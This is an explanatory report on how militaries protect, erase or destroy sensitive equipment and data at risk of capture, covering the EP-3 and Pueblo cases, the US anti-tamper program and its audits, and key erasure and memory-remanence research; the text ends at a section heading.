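# Protecting and destroying sensitive equipment that may be captured

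## What a captor can gain and what counts as protection

Armed forces and intelligence services send secret equipment to places where an opponent may seize it, such as ships and aircraft near hostile coasts, forward posts and embassies. Protecting this equipment means making sure that a captor, meaning anyone who takes physical possession of it against its owner's will, gets little of use from it. Owners build devices to resist or react to being opened, erase the secrets inside, and smash or burn what they cannot erase. After a loss, they change whatever the captor may have learned. Two well-documented tests of these measures are North Korea's capture of the intelligence ship USS Pueblo in 1968 and the emergency landing of a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft on the Chinese island of Hainan in 2001. The same problem now arises for the chips that run AI models and for the models themselves.

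The captured EP-3 carried a cipher machine, a laptop full of analysis software and a folder of documents. In *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, the Cryptologic Assessment Team (2001) told the heads of the Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA) what the captor had probably learned from each.

The crew had erased the secret settings in all sixteen cipher machines left aboard, so they could not decrypt any intercepted messages. A good engineer could still learn something about workmanship from them, such as how American designers make a device fail safely. The team worried that China would build similar features into its own machines and become harder to eavesdrop on.

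The laptop was a worse loss because it held programs for collecting and analysing radio signals, together with their source code, help files, tutorials and sample signals. The team believed that Chinese technicians copied the disks and then shattered them. Anyone with such a copy can run the programs and use the source code and tutorials to extend them.

A captor can act on the information in captured documents. The papers listed Chinese units and signals that the United States was collecting, with frequencies and call signs. They also showed that the United States had data on a Chinese communications system still under development.

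From losses like these, a captor may gain in four ways, by reading the secrets stored in a device, using the device, copying its design, or building countermeasures against it. The US military's anti-tamper program, which covers engineering meant to frustrate captors, works from a similar list. DoD's *What Is Anti Tamper* names reverse engineering, exploitation and the development of countermeasures. A captor can make some of these gains without the others. An erased cipher machine, for example, has a design to copy but no messages to read. Building countermeasures sometimes requires only a single fact. One of the facts lost with the EP-3 was that the United States could pick up and locate signals associated with Chinese submarines. A navy that learns this can change how its submarines transmit without understanding any of the equipment.

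### Ciphers, keys and Kerckhoffs's principle

A cipher is a rule for turning readable text into apparent nonsense and back again. One of the simplest shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that with a shift of three ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. The number three is the key, the short secret that sets how the rule applies. Anyone who knows the rule can try all 25 possible shifts in a few minutes, so this cipher offers little protection.

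A modern cipher machine has a far better rule and a far longer key. The machines on the EP-3 used 128-bit keys, which are strings of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2^128 such keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer that tried a trillion every second would need roughly 10^19 years to try them all. A good cipher needs a large number of keys, but that alone is not enough. A cipher that replaces each letter with another according to a scrambled alphabet has 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, yet hobbyists solve it with a pencil because the letters that replace common English letters are just as common in the encrypted message.

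In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon described a cipher machine as a family of transformations T₁, T₂, … Tₘ, from which the key i selects one. The sender turns the message M into the cryptogram E = TᵢM, and the receiver uses the same key to recover M = Tᵢ⁻¹E. A captor who takes the machine apart learns the whole family but still does not know i. Shannon noted that the key is the only thing the intended receiver knows that the codebreaker does not. He also noted that a machine with a single setting has only one key, so anyone who knows the system can read every message.

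In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without trouble. This applied to the tables, code dictionaries and apparatus, but not to the key. Kerckhoffs was concerned about capture. The French army relied on a code dictionary, and each extra copy was another that a unit could lose in an engagement. This risk in effect restricted enciphered messages to the commanders-in-chief. An army could issue a cipher much more widely if its capture did no harm.

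Shannon argued that assuming a fully informed enemy is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because an enemy eventually finds out how a system works, though a secret design may add protection until then. The NSA makes the same assumption about its cipher machines. According to the assessment team, it expects from the day it issues a machine that the machine will end up in enemy hands. By contrast, it had expected crews to protect or destroy signals intelligence equipment (which exploits other people's signals) before anyone could capture it, according to the summary in The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017).

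The principle makes a machine safe to lose only if the captor does not also get the key and the owner can switch to a new one afterwards. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents be able to change the key at will, and Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite him often forget it. Kerckhoffs thought this ability essential, but he warned that an army would be wrong to count on changing keys in practice during the confusion of a long campaign. The principle also protects only messages. The workmanship in the EP-3's cipher machines could still be copied, however well the crew had erased the keys.

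### Replaceable and lasting secrets

A replaceable secret, such as a key, is one that the owner can change after a loss so that the captured copy is no longer useful for new traffic. A lasting secret keeps its value to the captor whatever the owner does next. Examples are the laptop's source code and the weights of an AI model, which are the numbers that training produces, although the weights lose value as better models appear.

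Owners of replaceable secrets can limit the damage from a loss before it happens. *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1973), a series of lectures to NSA employees, describes the two standard techniques. Supersession is the regular replacement of keys and codes, most of them every 24 hours and a few every six hours. Compartmentation gives each key only to the units that need to communicate with each other, so a code lost by an artillery unit in the Pacific exposes nothing sent by the army in Europe. Because thousands of separate, short-lived keys were in use, Boak called the idea of "breaking the U.S. code" nonsense.

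A key can be both a replaceable and a lasting secret, because replacing it protects future messages but not past ones that somebody has recorded. Before leaving the EP-3, the crew tore up the remaining paper key tape by hand and scattered the pieces around the cabin. The NSA replaced nearly all the affected keys within 15 hours, but this couldn't protect messages already sent. If Chinese stations had recorded enciphered American traffic on 31 March and 1 April, and if technicians could piece the tape together, they could run the recordings through a captured machine and read them. American experts had shown that such reassembly was possible. The assessment team expected little harm, because the two days happened to fall on a weekend and the exposed traffic consisted of low-level tactical reports that quickly lose their value.

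Owners should therefore destroy used keys promptly, but they have not always made much effort to do so. *Section V Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, the NSA's study of the Pueblo loss, cites a Navy rule that set the destruction date at the 15th of the month after a key's period of use. Under that rule, a key for 1 January could remain in a ship's safe for another six weeks.

Some secrets can be replaced only slowly. One key on the EP-3 authenticated Global Positioning System signals for about 250,000 users worldwide, and changing it took 11 days. During that time a captor could in principle have fed false positions to receivers that relied on the key, though the team found no sign that anyone did.

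Lasting secrets can lose value too. The laptop's software dated from early 1999, and its makers issued a new version about every six months, so it showed China what American skill had been two years earlier. Much of the folder concerned China's own radio habits. The United States could not take that knowledge back, and the team estimated that if China changed call signs across its armed forces, American analysts would need between several months and a few years to catch up.

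### Two conditions, either of which is enough

A secret in captured equipment stays protected if it is fully destroyed before the captor takes control, or if extracting it takes longer than it stays valuable.

A hypothetical signals post with ten minutes between the alarm and the arrival of enemy troops illustrates the first condition. It has a cipher machine that erases its key in one second, and a 300-page folder with a shredder that takes 30 pages a minute. The staff can erase the key with almost ten minutes to spare, but shredding the folder takes the full ten minutes. If they spend the first two minutes making sure that the alarm is real, 60 pages survive. The time available for destruction starts only when the staff decide to destroy, and the amount of material matters as much as the speed of the tool. Destruction must also leave nothing recoverable. The EP-3's crew finished tearing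 up their key tape before they handed over the aircraft, but the torn tape still did not meet the condition.

Experts already disagreed about the second condition in Kerckhoffs's day. Some held that a cipher that takes three or four hours to break is good enough, because orders in war need to stay secret for only that long. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages need to stay secret for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged city to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has solved one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key.

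A little arithmetic shows how much the second reply matters. Let B be the time analysts need to break a key, counted from the first message sent in it, P the time the owner keeps using that key, and L the time for which a message stays valuable. The most exposed message is the one sent just before the key changes, which the enemy reads only B − P later. All the messages are therefore safe if

B > P + L.

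If B and L are both four hours, P has to be negative, which is impossible. The authorities' cipher fails even when the sender uses a new key for every message.

The condition is easy to meet when secrets are short-lived. Boak gave the example of an artillery spotter who calls for fire on a target and no longer needs secrecy once the shell lands. If L is ten minutes and the code changes every six hours, any code that takes more than six hours and ten minutes to break will do, and the NSA was willing to issue a mere slip of paper. At the other extreme, Boak wanted some messages to have resistance measured in "centuries of time and galaxies of energy".

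The same reasoning applies to a captured device, except that the captor attacks the hardware. Suppose a radio's key changes at midnight and a laboratory needs three days to extract the key from the captured set. The captor can never use it to read live traffic, but on the third day he can read whatever he recorded under the old key. This is harmless if the recordings contain only calls for artillery fire, but serious if they include next month's plan of attack. For the software on the laptop, L is measured in years, so a casing that resists attack for three days, or even three months, gives far too little protection.

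### How capable the captor is

All these times depend on who is extracting the information. Boak described the aim of his trade as making the opponent spend more to get a secret than the secret is worth to him. A standard of protection therefore has to specify the opponent's level of skill, money and time.

Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, quote a classification from an article on IBM's security products that divides attackers into three classes:

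- Class I, "clever outsiders", are often very intelligent but know too little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to exploit a weakness that already exists.
- Class II, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often excellent instruments.
- Class III, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists, analyse a system in depth and design new attacks on it. They may recruit Class II people to help.

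Anderson and Kuhn think the most important question is whether the attacker can be alone with the device. Their example is a security module that banks used to protect customers' PINs. A service engineer could disable its tamper circuits on one visit and take the keys on the next. The banks accepted this because they kept the modules in watched computer rooms. Nobody supervises a captor, who can return to the device as often as he likes.

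Their figures show roughly what each class could do at the time. An amateur could expose the working chip inside a smartcard with US$30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy. A Cambridge team reconstructed the layout of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and such work typically destroyed about six copies of a chip. Machines that cut and rewire the tracks on a chip cost several million dollars. The two-week figure does not apply to current processors, which have tens of billions of transistors, compared with 275,000 in the 80386. They also observed that attackers with small budgets rented time on the million-dollar machines and that students used professional laboratories for their projects. That observation has held up better than the two-week figure, and it suggests that Class I attackers may be able to rent equipment that seems available only to Class III.

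A militia that does not know how to open a captured radio may also be able to pass it to a government that does. According to the assessment team, others had already obtained every type of cipher machine left on the EP-3 before 2001, though China had not obtained them directly, and components of one type had been for sale on internet auction sites. An owner who plans protection only against the people most likely to seize the equipment will protect it too weakly if they can sell it to someone with a better laboratory.

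## Deciding what to protect: the US anti-tamper program

A modern weapon has thousands of parts, and nobody can afford to protect all of them against analysis by a government laboratory. Most don't need protection, because a captor would learn nothing useful from parts such as brackets and batteries. The US military uses a formal procedure to identify the few parts whose loss would matter and decide how much protection each one needs. The procedure covers weapons that the United States sells abroad as well as those it might lose in battle.

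The policy began in February 1999, when the under secretary of defense responsible for buying weapons told the services in a memorandum to start using anti-tamper techniques. In 2001 the same office made the Air Force the "executive agent", which runs the program for the whole department. In September 2015 the deputy secretary replaced the memoranda with the Department of Defense's Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015).

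The directive defines anti-tamper as systems engineering intended to "prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information (CPI). The purpose is to make it harder for someone who reverse engineers a weapon to build countermeasures, acquire the technology or alter the system. The department's policy is to "deter, impede, detect, and respond to" such exploitation. The prospect of years of work may deter a captor from starting, and a hard coating over a chip impedes one who does. A sensor can detect that the case has been opened, and a circuit can respond by erasing the keys. The department asks for cost-effective protection in proportion to the risk, with anti-tamper only "when warranted", so it doesn't require all of these measures for every weapon.

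### The procedure step by step

The program manager, the official responsible for developing a weapon, first identifies its CPI. A companion instruction, the Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), defines CPI as the elements that give US forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine that advantage. These elements may be algorithms or hardware, either in the weapon itself or in the equipment for training and maintenance.

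A part can be essential to a weapon without being critical program information (CPI). Woods (2022), the Pentagon's director for anti-tamper, made this distinction for a defense industry conference in *Critical Program Information Identification*. A missile will not fly without its battery, so engineers need to guard the battery against sabotage, but an opponent gains no advantage by taking it apart. A maintenance tester stays on the ground, but it may hold software that reveals how the missile works.

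Some CPI is "inherited", meaning that one program developed it and another built it into its own weapon. If the first program protects a chip well and the second leaves it unprotected, a captor will study the chip in the second program's weapon. The department therefore wants "horizontal protection", or similar protection for similar technology across all programs, and it keeps a database where managers can look up the CPI that other programs have listed.

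The manager then weighs the consequence of compromise and the item's exposure. The consequence is the damage to US military advantage, together with the time and money needed to regain it. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will get hold of the item, and it depends mostly on where forces use it. A radar on a test range in Nevada and an identical radar on a drone over hostile territory have the same consequence of compromise, but the drone's radar is far more exposed. Intelligence agencies also assess the threat, meaning how much foreign adversaries want the technology and how skilled they are at obtaining it. They rate individual countries on five factors, including competence in the technology and ability to absorb it.

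The manager then chooses techniques. One is to encrypt the weapon's software so that a copy is unintelligible without the key. Another is to cover the electronics with a thin opaque coating that is hard to remove without wrecking the components underneath. Engineers can combine the two, so that a captor who gets through the coating finds only encrypted data. The NSA checks that the encryption is about as strong as the other protections, because a weakness in either can undermine the other. For example, a captor who can read the key off the chip doesn't need to break the cipher.

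The manager records these decisions in an anti-tamper plan. The plan lists the CPI and the level of protection each item needs, describes the chosen techniques, and explains how to evaluate them and, where relevant, how to manage the keys. According to Woods's schedule, a first version is due 105 days before Milestone A, the first of three points at which a senior official decides whether a program may continue. Fuller versions follow as the design develops.

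People from outside the program must then evaluate the protection. Their independence is limited, because they answer to the service buying the weapon or to another part of the department. The Air Force adds a second check by giving the official who approves the program written advice on whether the plan is adequate.

The last step applies to weapons for foreign buyers. Before any system containing CPI leaves the country, the Air Force, together with the Pentagon's policy office and the service concerned, confirms that the system meets the anti-tamper requirements. Once delivered, an exported weapon is outside American control even if nobody captures it. The buyer may open it, resell it, or lose it in a war that doesn't involve the United States. But the department wants to sell weapons, because sales lower the price of each unit and help allies fight alongside American forces. One of the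 directive's two stated policies is to support such sales while preserving the US investment in the technology.

Woods listed events that should prompt a manager to reconsider what to protect, including a known compromise, a new threat and progress in commercial technology. A detector that gave US forces an advantage ten years ago may now be for sale to anyone, in which case protecting it wastes money.

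### What auditors found in 2004

In *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well the policy was working. Its staff contacted 17 weapon programs, 12 of which reported having critical technologies, and studied six in depth. They chose programs that had experience with the policy rather than sampling at random, and most of the costs they reported were the programs' own estimates. The study is good evidence of the kinds of problems managers had, but it cannot show how common each kind was.

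Managers had difficulty with the first step, identifying critical technologies. One claimed that his system had 400, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another classed an entire system as a single critical technology, which the agency broke down into about 15. Including too much spreads money over parts that don't need protection. Two other managers told the department that their systems had no critical technologies, and a committee that oversees exports of stealth technology ordered both to reconsider. In another case, two services used the same technology but only one protected it.

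In the most worrying case, a manager said that his weapon needed no anti-tamper protection because none of its critical technologies were classified, but the policy made no exception for unclassified technologies. His office estimated that the military had already lost 30 of the weapons in operations, and the department had reported that the technology was a target for reverse engineering.

GAO also found that protection was expensive for the programs that attempted it:

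- One program estimated that anti-tamper added $31 million, or 10 percent, to its total unit cost. Officials feared that the largest buyer would have to order fewer.
- Another needed $56 million more, also 10 percent, and was waiting for separate funding before it tried to protect anything.
- A third expected to spend $87 million on protecting two technologies, with half of the money going on tests. The work might take five years, and the program planned to do it only if the department approved the system for export.
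- A fourth signed a $12.5 million contract after rejecting some of the techniques in the contractor's original $35 million proposal. The contractor expected protection to add $3,372 to the price of each unit, and the work contributed to a six-month delay.

Program managers are responsible for cost and schedule, and most programs got no extra money for anti-tamper. A manager who reported no critical technologies avoided the expense, and at the time did not need the service's anti-tamper office to agree. GAO did not accuse anyone of exploiting this, but it warned that the policy competed with managers' other goals.

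Protective coatings caused technical problems too. In one program, the coating team did not coordinate with the other engineers, who discovered just before production that the coating made the system malfunction. The program had to get a waiver to run a test without it. A second program could not copy the techniques used on a similar weapon, so it tried a general-purpose coating, which also caused malfunctions. It asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a new coating and other protections that worked. Problems like these are why half of the $87 million was for testing, and why officials advised programs to plan for anti-tamper from the start. Engineers who add a coating late may have to redesign the electronics underneath.

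A program with very small internal components had no suitable anti-tamper technique. Researchers had expected to finish one in 2002, but by the time of the audit the date had slipped to 2006. In the meantime, American personnel went abroad with the system and kept it in a locked room. Guards and locks give no protection once an enemy has taken the room, and officials admitted that such measures can be less reliable than protection inside the device.

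### The 2008 follow-up and later changes

When GAO returned to the subject in *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), the department had produced a guidebook, a website and an online course, but all the 2004 recommendations were still open. The auditors interviewed officials from 14 program offices. Seven were considering or using anti-tamper protection, and the other seven were not on the lists of programs doing so.

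The services still did not agree on what they were supposed to protect. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies as CPI. The Navy used the term for software and called the hardware "critical technologies". One joint program included companies' proprietary information in its CPI. A database meant to list all identified CPI was incomplete because the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency did not contribute to it. Two offices might list the same chip under different names or not list it at all, so nobody could check for horizontal protection.

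Judging the threat was hard as well. Some programs received contradictory intelligence reports, typically about foreign countries' ability to reverse engineer equipment. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that produced assessments completed none for about six months of 2006. A manager who misjudges the opponent either leaves the technology exposed or pays for more protection than the weapon needs.

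Four of the five programs that had reached the point of choosing techniques had trouble deciding how much protection was enough. They had no accepted model for comparing the strength of different solutions or estimating their cost. The Missile Defense Agency had built a risk model, but the Air Force office and the services found it too long and complicated to use. This difficulty seems to be the most serious of the findings, because a better list of technologies helps only if managers can also tell whether a given protection would delay a capable laboratory for a month or for ten years.

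GAO wanted a formal department-wide instruction, but the department disagreed, saying it was already updating a related one. In its status record for the 2008 report, GAO later marked this recommendation as implemented, but cited as evidence a manual that the department was still writing and hoped to finish in October 2013. The 2015 directive supplied much of what GAO had asked for, including clear responsibilities and a single definition of CPI for anti-tamper.

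It did not end the confusion. In his 2022 briefing, Woods reported that companies complained that the department still used several definitions of CPI and that its identification of CPI was often not "accurate, consistent, or repeatable". Companies also objected to paying to protect old technology. Woods proposed a new term, "technology advantage elements", for the parts of a fielded system that a captor could reverse engineer, and told the conference that an update of the directive was under way.

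The most recent revision, from December 2020, only moved responsibility for the directive to the under secretary for research and engineering. *DoW Directives*, the public list kept by the department (now the Department of War), has entries from as late as June 2026 and still gives the 2020 revision as current.

The budget has changed much more than the rules. In 2004 the Air Force office had two full-time staff and oversaw about $8 million a year. The Air Force's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agent* (2010), a budget document, lists spending of $20.4 million in fiscal 2009. For fiscal 2026 the Air Force requested $63.0 million, according to HigherGov's *Anti-Tamper Technology Executive Agency*, a commercial summary of the defense budget. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) shows that Congress provided $62.8 million. It also lists a request for $130.6 million in fiscal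 2027, more than double the 2026 amount, but does not include a reason for the increase.

These sums pay for central work such as research, laboratory equipment and the review of plans. The Navy has a separate budget line, and weapon programs generally pay to protect their own systems. One program expected to spend $87 million on two technologies, more than ten times the central budget at the time, so the total cost of anti-tamper is probably much higher than the published budgets.

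### Delay, and the difficulty of measuring it

GAO said in its 2004 report that anti-tamper techniques "will not prevent exploitation" and are meant to delay or discourage it. The directive's aim is to "prevent or delay", but GAO's version is safer to plan on because a captor may have several copies to practise on. Encryption does not remove the problem, because a weapon has to decrypt its own software to work. Unless the crew load the key shortly before use, it is stored inside the weapon, where a good enough laboratory may find it.

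Delay is still worth paying for if it lasts until the secret has lost its value. Horgan's article from the Air Force's anti-tamper office, *Protect your Program's Secrets*, describes the benefit as added "longevity" for CPI.

Outsiders cannot tell how often anti-tamper measures delay a captor for long enough. The department usually classifies the techniques used on a particular system, and it restricts some of them even further. This secrecy is sensible because an adversary who knew what a coating was made of could look for a solvent before he had a weapon to try it on, and could plan a way around the sensors if he knew where they were. But it also prevents independent researchers from attacking the protections and publishing how long they lasted, as they routinely do with ciphers. Failures are hard to observe as well, since a government that has copied a weapon has good reason to keep quiet.

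Keeping the techniques secret departs from Kerckhoffs's principle but suits a program that aims only for delay. However, if a design relies on secrecy, a captor who defeats it on one weapon may greatly weaken it on every other weapon that uses it.

In 2008 GAO stated that it had not evaluated whether any program's protection was sufficient. The Defense Department had paid Sandia National Laboratories to study the general effectiveness of anti-tamper techniques, but GAO reported no results from that work. The public evidence shows that anti-tamper costs money and is difficult to apply, but not how many months or years of delay it provides.

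Secrecy also made the program harder to run. The early handbook for managers contained classified information, so the department had to confirm that an office could store it before sending a copy. Some managers never learned that the handbook existed.

### An illustration: a missile seeker for export

The following example is invented, except for two prices from GAO's 2004 report. Suppose an allied air force wants to buy an American missile with an infrared seeker, the front section that finds an aircraft by its heat and steers the missile towards it.

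The program manager considers three parts. The battery is an ordinary commercial product, so it isn't CPI. The infrared detector is very good, but it isn't CPI either, because similar ones are on the market and a captor couldn't learn how to manufacture it by examining it. An opponent who reads the software that distinguishes an aircraft from a decoy flare could design flares that fool every missile of this type, including those on American aircraft. The manager therefore lists the software as CPI and estimates that engineers would need three years to write a replacement, test it and install it in all the missiles.

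Exposure comes next. While only American forces hold the missile, the manager puts the chance that an opponent obtains an intact seeker at 1 percent a year. With the ally's stock included, the estimate rises to 5 percent. Over ten years the chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10 percent without the sale, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent with it.

Losing a missile has the same consequence abroad as in an American depot, but is four times as likely abroad. Protection that seemed unnecessary in the depot may therefore be worthwhile abroad.

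To choose the techniques, the manager compares three periods. D is the time a capable laboratory needs to extract the software, U is the time before the United States learns of the loss, and R is the three years needed for the replacement. The software stays secret for long enough if

D > U + R.

Engineers estimate that encrypting the software and coating the processor would give a D of two years, which is too short even if the ally reports a loss the same day. Adding sensors that erase the key when someone opens the seeker raises the estimate to four years, which is enough if the United States learns of the loss within a year. If the ally hides the loss for 18 months out of embarrassment, the sum on the right is four and a half years and the protection fails. The manager might therefore ask for regular inspections of the ally's stock, which shorten U and may be cheaper than another layer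 of hardware.

The manager can estimate the cost from the figures of the program that signed the $12.5 million contract and expected to pay $3,372 per unit. Protecting 1,000 seekers would cost about $15.9 million, or $15,900 each, and protecting 10,000 would cost about $46.2 million, or $4,600 each. Design and testing make up most of the cost of a small order, so a manager who can use the same design in the American missiles gets much better value.

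The weak point in this reasoning is D, because the manager has no public record of similar devices under attack and must estimate it from classified tests and the judgement of specialists. If the real figure is two and a half years instead of four, the whole package is inadequate, and the United States may not find out until flares begin to decoy the missiles.

The manager could avoid relying on D by selling the ally a seeker with older software that contains no CPI. The program would then have to maintain two versions, and the ally would get a missile that modern flares fool more easily. But an opponent who captured one would learn little about the software in the American missiles.

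## Erasing keys and data on command

The sensors in the missile seeker delayed the captor by two more years because they erased a key before the captor could reach it. Engineers call the rapid erasure of keys and other secret values zeroization. The EP-3's crew zeroized all sixteen cipher machines they left behind. Zeroization fails if the memory keeps traces of the key or if somebody has forgotten a copy.

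### How a device erases its key

The operator of a field radio that encrypts speech loads a key from a paper tape or a small electronic loader. The radio keeps the key in static memory (SRAM), where each bit is a tiny circuit that stays in one of two states while it has power. A battery preserves the key when the radio is off. *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM* (Skorobogatov, 2002) describes static memory as the typical place for keys in security processors, which cut its power when someone tampers with them. Static memory suits this use because a circuit can overwrite it in billionths of a second. Flash memory, the kind in memory cards, needs no battery, but a chip can erase it only in large blocks, which is far slower.

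Using a key creates more copies of it. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher for bulk data, expands a 32-byte key into 240 bytes of "round keys" and applies them one after another. Anyone who finds the round keys can calculate the original key, so the radio has to erase them too, along with any key data left in the processor.

Erasure starts when the operator presses a switch, when a command arrives from elsewhere, or when a sensor detects that someone is opening the case. The radio stops encrypting and writes zeros, ones or random values over every place that held the key. Switching off the memory is not enough. In *RAM as source of entropy*, an exchange on a mailing list for builders of security hardware, one engineer recommended overwriting the memory and also connecting its supply line to ground whenever the power is off. An unconnected supply line seems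 to make the contents last much longer.

The radio can confirm the erasure by reading the cells back and comparing them with what it has just written, then show the operator a light or a message. The operator can also try to send something, since a radio without a key should not encrypt. Neither check would reveal a copy stored where the erasing circuit doesn't reach.

### Erasing a disk by erasing its key

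Suppose the radio's owners also have a one-terabyte drive full of recordings. If they can overwrite it at 5 gigabytes a second, the job takes

10^12 bytes ÷ (5 × 10^9 bytes per second) = 200 seconds.

If the enemy arrives after 50 seconds, three-quarters of the recordings are still there.

Now suppose the drive has encrypted all its data with a 256-bit key. The staff need to erase only the key, which is 32 bytes long. Writing 32 bytes at the same rate takes 6.4 billionths of a second. A real drive also needs time to process the command, but the whole operation typically takes a fraction of a second, according to *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The advantage grows with the size of the drive, because the key stays the same length. Overwriting a 20-terabyte archive at the same speed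 would take more than an hour.

This shortcut is called cryptographic erasure. The recordings stay on the drive as ciphertext, scrambled data that is useless without the key. Many modern drives encrypt automatically, and the user cannot turn this off. Such a drive may also encrypt its data key with a second key, called a wrapping key, so that destroying the wrapping key makes every stored copy of the data key useless.

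Erasing keys is most useful for information that must stay secret for a long time. If the information is encrypted, staff can protect it by quickly destroying a 32-byte key, which they can't do with paper files.

### What the shortcut depends on

Four things must hold before the staff can rely on it:

- **All the data is encrypted.** Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against using cryptographic erasure if someone turned the encryption on after storing sensitive data, or if nobody knows whether that happened. The older, unencrypted data may still be on the drive.
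- **No other copy of the key survives within the captor's reach.** Administrators often keep backup keys so that a forgotten password doesn't cost them their data. Encryption software, as opposed to encryption built into the drive, typically stores its keys among the ordinary files, where it is hard to be sure of erasing every copy.
- **Nothing readable is left in working memory.** A running computer holds its open files there in readable form, usually with the disk key beside them. The same goes for the weights of an AI model while it runs.
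- **The cipher is sound and the key is hard to guess.** The captor will attack whichever of the two is weaker.

Erasing a key does not protect the data if the device calculates that key from a PIN alone, because the captor can calculate it again. A six-digit PIN has a million possible values. If the captor can copy the drive and try 1,000 a second, he will get through them all in less than 17 minutes. Erasure protects the data only if the key also depends on a long random value that the device has destroyed.

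The cipher, AES, has held up well. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic used one of its models to find a new attack on a shortened version of AES, which has fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the result affected no system in use. The cryptographer Jon Callas pointed out that the attack needs 2^105 pieces of data, and thought this would never happen in our universe (Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*). AES works on blocks of 16 bytes, and a full one-terabyte drive contains about 2^36 of them. If each piece of data is one block, a captor with the drive would need roughly 10^20 times more data to attack even the shortened cipher.

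### Traces that stay in memory

Data remanence is the survival of data after power loss, deletion or overwriting. Its cause and remedy depend on the type of memory.

**Static memory** can keep its data for many seconds or even minutes after the power goes off if it is cooled, as engineers learned in the 1980s. Skorobogatov recounts in a later paper that the effect began at about −20 °C in the chips of the time. Some manufacturers added a sensor that erased the memory below that temperature.

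In 2002 Skorobogatov measured how long newer chips kept their data at different temperatures and concluded that the old −20 °C threshold no longer held. His poster in *Hardware Security* shows tests from room temperature down to about −50 °C, with the supply pin unconnected, in which data lasted for up to 10 hours. He also found large differences between chips. A designer therefore has to test the chip that will go into the device instead of relying on the textbook threshold.

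More recent chips still show the effect. In *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, Hoque, Halseide and colleagues found that almost 100 percent of the data survived for up to 600 milliseconds at −25 °C. A person could not move a chip by hand in that time, but a circuit could easily switch the power off and on again. The defender also has ample time, because a device that overwrites its key in a few millionths of a second finishes long before the data would have faded.

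A key stored in the same memory cells for years may leave a faint imprint that remains even after the device overwrites them, because currents and voltages gradually alter the transistors. *Data Remanence in Semiconductor Devices* (Gutmann, 2001) examines the physical causes. The usual remedy is to move the key regularly or swap its zeros and ones, so that no cell holds the same value for long.

**Working memory** in computers is mostly dynamic memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the computer has to renew it many times a second. *Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that the contents last for several seconds at room temperature after the renewal stops, even if someone pulls the memory out of the computer. Many people had assumed that the contents vanished immediately.

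Those few seconds were enough for what they called a cold boot attack. They cut the power of a running computer, restarted it at once with a small program and copied whatever was still in memory. To gain more time, they cooled the memory to about −50 °C by spraying it with an upturned can of air duster. Fewer than 1 percent of the bits then decayed in 10 minutes without power, which was long enough to move the memory to another machine. They searched the copy for disk keys and used the round keys to repair errors, since a damaged bit is inconsistent with the intact bits elsewhere. They defeated several popular disk encryption products this way, without special equipment.

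The attack doesn't work as well on some later hardware. Many laptops and phones have their memory soldered in place, which makes it hard to move quickly to another machine. Some processors also encrypt everything they send to working memory with a key that never leaves the processor, so a captor who chills and removes the memory gets only ciphertext.

Secrets kept inside the processor can still be stolen. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes an attack, Volt Boot, that needs no cooling. Many chips power their processor cores and internal memories through separate lines. An attacker who keeps the memory's line powered from outside can restart the rest of the chip and read what the memory still holds. The trade journal Design & Reuse's *Secure Your Security Key in On-Chip SRAM* judged that physical attacks on memory inside a large chip were probably feasible only for organisations such as intelligence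 services. A military device has to withstand those attackers. Its best defence is to overwrite the key before they get the device, because neither cooling nor outside power can preserve a key that has been overwritten.

The owner of a **flash drive** may be unable to overwrite its data at all. Flash memory cannot replace data in place, so when a user saves a new version of a file, the drive writes it to fresh cells and leaves the old version until the block holding it is erased. Drives also have spare cells that the computer cannot address. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of memory, of which the user can access only 900. Old data may remain in the other 124, where no overwriting program can reach it.

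For *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), Wei, Grupp and colleagues erased drives by various methods and then read the memory chips directly, bypassing the electronics that normally stand between the chips and the computer. Every technique for erasing a single file failed. At least 10 megabytes of a 1,000-megabyte file survived each time, according to the project's page, *Non-Volatile Systems Laboratory* (2011). Overwriting the whole drive twice usually worked, but sometimes left data behind.

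The drives' built-in erase commands were effective when they worked, but only four of the seven drives that Wei and colleagues could check carried them out reliably. One of the others reported success but left all of its data intact. This fault is especially dangerous when staff are abandoning a post, because they would see the confirmation and leave.

These results describe the drives of 2011. Manufacturers have since added standard commands that cover the spare cells, and automatic encryption has become common. The buyer must still trust that the manufacturer implemented both correctly. Encryption makes erasure harder to check, because a drive full of ciphertext looks the same whether or not the key has been erased.

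### Current guidance

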